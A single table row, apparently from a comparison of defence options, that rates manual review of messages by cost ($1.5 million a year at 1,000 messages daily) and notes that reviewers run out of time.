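| Manual review of messages | In step with attempts | At five minutes each, 1,000 messages a day cost $1.5 million a year | Reviewers run out of time |
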